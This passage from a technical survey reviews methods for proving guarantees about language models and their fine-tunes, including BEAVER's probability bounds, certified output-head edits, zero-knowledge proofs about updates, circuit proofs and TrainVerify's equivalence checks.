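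The input region stays manageable for a listed text because only the prompt varies, over P, while the 500 tokens after it are fixed. The verifier bounds one next-token probability at each of the 500 positions. A statement about everything the model might write is much harder to prove, because the bound must hold after every sequence of tokens the model could generate.

If a verifier could prove the 0.01 bound for all those sequences, the total effect would be smaller than the factor of 148 suggests. Probabilities at each step add up to 1, so fine-tuning can't raise all of them, and the changes largely cancel on average. Standard inequalities limit the average change in log-probability to 0.01²/2 per token, or 0.025 over 500 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, fine-tuning can then raise or lower the probability that the finished text has any given property, such as containing an insult, by at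 most about 0.11. For a rare property, the factor of 148 gives the tighter limit.

These errors don't accumulate when both models always pick their most likely token. If they choose the same token at every step, they write the same text, so the verifier only has to prove agreement along the reference model's answer. But if even one step is unproved, the texts may differ from that point on. If the reference model is confident at 95 percent of positions, a 500-token answer has 25 positions that δ-Top-1 equivalence doesn't cover.

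For a single prompt, a tool can also explore the possible texts as a tree that branches at every token. Gross and colleagues keep only the most likely tokens at each step and pool the remaining probability in a separate end state. Keeping three tokens per step still gives about 3.5 billion texts after 20 steps. If those three tokens have 90 percent of the probability at each step, the texts in the tree together account for only 12 percent of the total probability. BEAVER also searches such a tree and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a single model's output satisfies a rule, one prompt at a time.

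## Guarantees obtained on language models so far

Nobody appears to have published a proven bound on the difference between a billion-parameter language model and its fine-tune. Researchers have proved other properties of language models, including models with hundreds of billions of weights. None of these proofs requires bounding a whole transformer over a continuous region of inputs. How each proof avoids this largely determines how useful it could be for comparing a model with its fine-tune.

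### BEAVER: all the answers to one prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the total probability of the responses that satisfy a rule, such as containing no toxic language. A separate program checks each response against the rule. BEAVER computes bounds because the exact probability can be #P-hard to compute, as Feng and Stiller proved for leaks.

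The tool builds a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty one, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks the most probable branch that it has not yet resolved.
2. If the response on that branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token and adds a branch for each.
3. If the response is finished, BEAVER applies the rule, which doesn't require running the model.

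The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses that passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Both bounds hold after every step, so a user can stop the search at any time. Otherwise the search ends when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

In a toy example from the BEAVER paper, a model writes a shell command in response to a request to list files, and the rule forbids commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found three allowed responses, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one forbidden response, with probability 0.09. The probability of an allowed response therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The remaining probability of 0.33 belongs to branches with probabilities of at most 0.08 each.

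Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search of this kind reaches a given tolerance with fewer model runs than BEAVER. Any such search has to expand every partial response whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens but adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds remain sound.

One study tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts per task: leaking email addresses, writing insecure C or C++ code, and producing toxic text. Responses could have at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. A prompt counted as risky if the model's probability of breaking the rule was provably above 10 percent, and as safe if it was provably 10 percent or less. On toxicity, Llama-3.3-70B had 279 risky prompts, 1 safe prompt and 20 undecided ones. Qwen3-4B had 54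 risky, 142 safe and 104 undecided.

BEAVER took about two minutes per code or toxicity prompt. It worked on 32 prompts at once, so it finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two for the 70-billion-parameter model. BEAVER can handle models of this size because it only runs them on actual token sequences, so it never has to bound a softmax or a product.

### Running BEAVER on a model and its fine-tune

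Wadhwa and colleagues did not compare models with their fine-tunes, so what follows is a derivation. Suppose that, for one prompt, BEAVER bounds the probability of an acceptable response by [L₁, U₁] in the reference model and by [L₂, U₂] in the updated model. The change in that probability then lies in

**[L₂ − U₁, U₂ − L₁].**

If the bounds are [0.95, 0.98] before fine-tuning and [0.60, 0.75] after it, fine-tuning lowered the probability by between 0.20 and 0.38. Two runs of BEAVER can therefore prove that a fine-tune made the answers to a prompt worse.

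They are less useful for proving that little has changed. If both models are identical, the true difference is 0, but the formula gives a range from −(U − L) to U − L because it treats every unresolved response as acceptable in one model and unacceptable in the other. The same problem arises when a verifier bounds two ReLU networks separately and subtracts.

For Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the bounds was only 0.004 on email addresses, where a few short answers have nearly all the probability. On the other two tasks it was much larger, and reducing it took many more runs:

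| Tolerance | Runs per prompt, code | Gap, code | Runs per prompt, toxicity | Gap, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Exploring the same tree with both models gives the exact differences between resolved responses, but unresolved responses contribute as much uncertainty as before.

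A differential verifier could supply the missing information. Suppose it proved that fine-tuning changes each token's log-probability by at most 0.001 along every unresolved response. The probability of a 32-token response would then change by a factor of at most e^0.032, or about 1.03. If the unresolved responses had a total probability of 0.224 in the reference model, they could contribute at most about 0.007 to the difference, in either direction. BEAVER would handle the likely responses, and the differential verifier would handle the rest. However, no existing verifier can prove such a bound for a model of this size.

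Each of BEAVER's proofs also covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their test prompts at random from sets of 4,096 to 10,000, which allows statistical conclusions about each whole set. For example, with 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the email prompts are risky for every model tested. Checking all 5,000 toxicity prompts would take about 6 hours per model at the measured average speed and would give a proof about the whole list rather than a statistical conclusion.

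The bounds apply to responses sampled at temperature 1 (with the model's probabilities unchanged) and cut off at the length limit. They also take the computed probabilities as given. Wadhwa and colleagues found that these probabilities vary slightly from run to run, probably for the same reasons as the rounding errors discussed earlier.

### Certified edits to the output head

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, compare models with different weights. They study the *output head*, the final matrix that turns a token's vector into logits, after quantizing its weights to a few possible values. They look for weights that can be changed in any combination without changing the model's predictions. They use these harmless edits mainly to tighten bounds on a model's average loss on new text.

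Part of the result is deterministic. Let each weight in the head be 1 or −1, up to a common scale, and let vⱼ be the largest absolute value that coordinate j of the incoming vector takes on a list of contexts. Flipping a weight's sign changes the weight by 2, so it changes that token's logit by at most 2vⱼ. Summing these bounds over the editable weights for token k gives a limit Lₖ on how far its logit can move. If the winning token w leads every other token k by more than L_w + Lₖ in every listed context, no combination of flips can change any of these predictions.

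For example, suppose token k has two editable weights, and the coordinates they multiply never exceed 0.1 and 0.2 in magnitude. Then Lₖ = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If L_w = 0.3, a lead of more than 0.9 is enough.

On GPT-2, Eamaz and Soltanalian found 50,623 weights that pass this test on a list of 23,735 contexts. All 2^50,623 versions of the head therefore make the same predictions on that list. The test requires the unedited model's vectors and logits for each context, but not running any of the edited models.

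The guarantee depends on how the model stores its keys and values for earlier tokens. The full set of edits remained safe when the model stored both in 8 bits, but some edits failed under stronger compression. A subset of 38,783 weights was safe in all five storage formats tested, compared with the unedited model in the same format.

This proves Top-1 equivalence, which difference bounds usually can't do. It works here because the contexts form a finite list, so every lead is a known number. The certificate is useful because it covers far more altered models than anyone could run. For a single fine-tune, developers could check the same list by running both models.

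The results for larger models are statistical. For OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, Eamaz and Soltanalian selected 27,550 editable weights and tested them on 8,192 new passages. For each passage, the margin test again covered every combination of sign flips. It failed on 4 passages with 8-bit keys and values, and on 6 with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values.

From these counts, they conclude that some permitted combination changes a required prediction on at most 0.217 percent of new passages in the first format and 0.260 percent in the second. For SmolLM2-1.7B, with 21,874 editable weights and a context of 1,024 tokens, the limits are 0.121 and 0.292 percent. These limits hold with high confidence for text drawn from the same source, but they don't cover prompts chosen because the predictions change on them.

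The test also assumes that fine-tuning leaves the vector entering the head unchanged. LoRA and RLHF usually change earlier layers, so this vector changes too. If it changes by δφ, the winner's lead over token k changes by a further (c_w − cₖ) · δφ, where c_w and cₖ are the two tokens' rows in the head. To allow for this term, a verifier would need a bound on δφ, which requires a difference bound for all the earlier layers. The certified edits are also easier to certify than a fine-tune because Eamaz and Soltanalian choose to edit weights that have little effect.

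### Cryptographic proofs about an update

An auditor may want to check an update without seeing the weights. Shang and colleagues designed *zero-knowledge proofs* for this purpose, which convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The original developer and the fine-tuner first publish *commitments*, short codes that prevent them from substituting other weights later. The fine-tuner then proves that the update belongs to an agreed class:

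- **Low rank.** The fine-tuner encodes the weight change as a polynomial and commits to r pairs of simpler polynomials whose products should add up to it. The auditor compares the two sides at a random point. For matrices of up to 4,096 × 4,096, an update of higher rank passes with a probability below 2⁻²⁴³.
- **Few changed weights.** The fine-tuner commits to a hidden list of at most k changes. The auditor checks that a random weighted sum of all the weight differences equals the same sum over the listed changes.
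- **Small norm.** The proof multiplies every entry of the update by a random sign and adds up the results. It repeats this several times, and every sum must stay below a threshold.

Shang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA:

| Part of the model | Blocks | Limit on the update | Proof size | Time to create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 48 | rank at most 8 | 106 KB | 1.4 minutes |
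| MLP matrices | 24 | norm at most 3.0 | 1.6 MB | 4.6 minutes |
| Token embedding | 1 | at most 200 changed entries | 30 KB | 12 seconds |

The whole proof covers 73 blocks and is 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight differences. Creating it took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The prototype simulates the polynomial commitments, so a secure implementation would have different timings.

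The argument for the norm limit contains an error. It uses an inequality that limits how often a random sum is large as if it limited how often the sum is small. A counterexample derived here shows that this matters. With 40 random sums and an allowed error rate of 0.5 percent, as in the tests, the formula sets the threshold at 4.4 times the norm limit. An update that changes a single weight by four times the limit always gives a sum of four times the limit, which is below the threshold, so it always passes. Shang and colleagues' theorem would put the norm of an accepted update at no more than about 1.35 times the limit. The proofs for rank and sparsity don't use this inequality.

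Even a correct proof of this kind would not give a useful difference bound. A rank limit does not restrict the size of an update, because multiplying B by 1,000 leaves the rank of BA unchanged. The 200 changed embedding entries can also be arbitrarily large. A norm limit gives only the Lipschitz bound discussed earlier, which is far too loose for a deep transformer.

Rounding also complicates the exact rank check. If developers merge a LoRA update into the original matrix and round the result to bfloat16, the stored difference includes rounding errors and will usually have a much higher rank than 8. The check would then have to use the unrounded update, which differs slightly from the deployed one.

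*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also known as VeriLoRA, that creates zero-knowledge proofs that each step of LoRA training followed the declared computation, including the forward pass, the gradients and the weight updates. The proofs cover how an update was produced, not the properties of the update itself. The system reduces a claim about a matrix product to a check at a random point. For operations such as softmax, it proves that the values used appear in a public table. The experiments include models with up to 13 billion parameters.

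A valid training proof doesn't limit how the model's outputs change, since training on harmful examples also passes if it is executed correctly. But if a differential verifier proved a difference bound for two particular sets of weights, cryptographic commitments could help an auditor confirm that the deployed model uses one of those sets.

### Proofs about a small circuit

Somani verifies a small part of the GPT-2-sized model whose layer normalization was removed in the earlier experiment. The model's task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A *circuit* for this task keeps a few connections between the model's components and sets the contributions of all the others to zero.

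Somani first tried to find such circuits in the trained model. The best small circuit for quotation marks had 17 connections and made the right choice on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit was correct on all 512 prompts only when it included all 144 attention heads.

The verified circuit is partly constructed, because Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. This removes the products of queries and keys. Further training changed only the value and output matrices of these heads. The final circuit needs only one of the two heads and has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the replaced head, and from that head to the logits.

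On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the proofs establish four properties:

- The circuit always chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to the prompt that are irrelevant to the task don't affect its choice.
- Each connection is necessary, since removing it changes the choice on 640 of the prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector moves by up to 0.01.

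Checking all four took 67 seconds. The last property covers infinitely many vectors, but these are small changes just before the logits, so the proof doesn't have to propagate a region through the transformer.

The circuit's connection to the full model is empirical. Somani ran the full model and found that it also chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. Nothing guarantees that the circuit and the full model agree on other prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The full model also has another way to do the task, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when Somani switched off both replaced heads.

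This limits what circuit proofs could show about a fine-tune. If a circuit from the reference model and one from the updated model both provably match the same program on a list of prompts, the two circuits agree on those prompts. To conclude that the full models also agree, developers would have to show that each model matches its circuit on every prompt in the list. They can currently do this only by running both models on the list, which already shows whether the models agree.

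With the replaced heads switched off, the models before and after Somani's training give exactly the same output for every input, because training changed only weights inside those heads. Similarly, removing a LoRA adapter restores the reference model. Neither fact shows how the models differ when the heads or the adapter are in use.

### TrainVerify: equivalence for 671 billion parameters

*TrainVerify* (2025), by Lu, Miao and colleagues, covers the largest models in these proofs. Training a large language model can take thousands of GPUs, so software must divide each layer's computation among them. Leaving out the step that adds up partial results, for example, can spoil the training without causing an error message. TrainVerify proves that the divided computation of one training step gives the same results as the model's original definition, for every input.

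| Model | GPUs in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama3-70B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama3-405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16B version | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236B version | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

The verification ran on a single machine with a 32-core processor and 1.34 TB of memory. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 known bugs from real training systems, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute.

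The method scales to these models because it compares two ways of computing the same function. For example, one GPU can calculate a₁b₁ and another a₂b₂, and adding the results gives a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ whatever the four numbers are. TrainVerify can therefore treat weights and inputs as unknowns in a formula, without reading the 405 billion weights.

The formulas also don't need full-sized matrices. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same rule, so a mistake in how the software divides the product would show up even in a very small one. Lu and colleagues prove that, for the operations they consider, equality on suitable small matrices guarantees equality at full size. In their tests, increasing the length of the token vectors from 1,024 to 16,384 hardly affected the verification time.

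Depth is also much less of a problem for TrainVerify than for difference bounds. TrainVerify cuts the computation into stages and proves that equal inputs to each stage give equal outputs. Because the equality is exact, chaining hundreds of stages adds no error, and TrainVerify can check many of them in parallel.

None of this carries over to a model and its fine-tune, which use the same formula with different weights. If the weights are treated as unknowns, Wx and (W + ΔW)x are not equal, and a solver would return a counterexample. To bound their difference, a verifier has to use the actual entries of ΔW. Each entry can have a different value, so a small matrix can't stand in for the full one. After the first changed layer, the next stage also no longer receives equal inputs in the two models.

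Symbolic equivalence could still help with a different step in deploying a fine-tune. Developers can run a LoRA model with the adapter separate or merge it into the original weights, and

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

for all values of W, B, A and x. A tool like TrainVerify should be able to prove that the two versions are equivalent, even for a very large model, though Lu and colleagues did not test this. If a differential verifier had bounded one version, the bound would then also apply to the other in exact arithmetic. A proof about the deployed model would still need an allowance for rounding, which TrainVerify leaves out.
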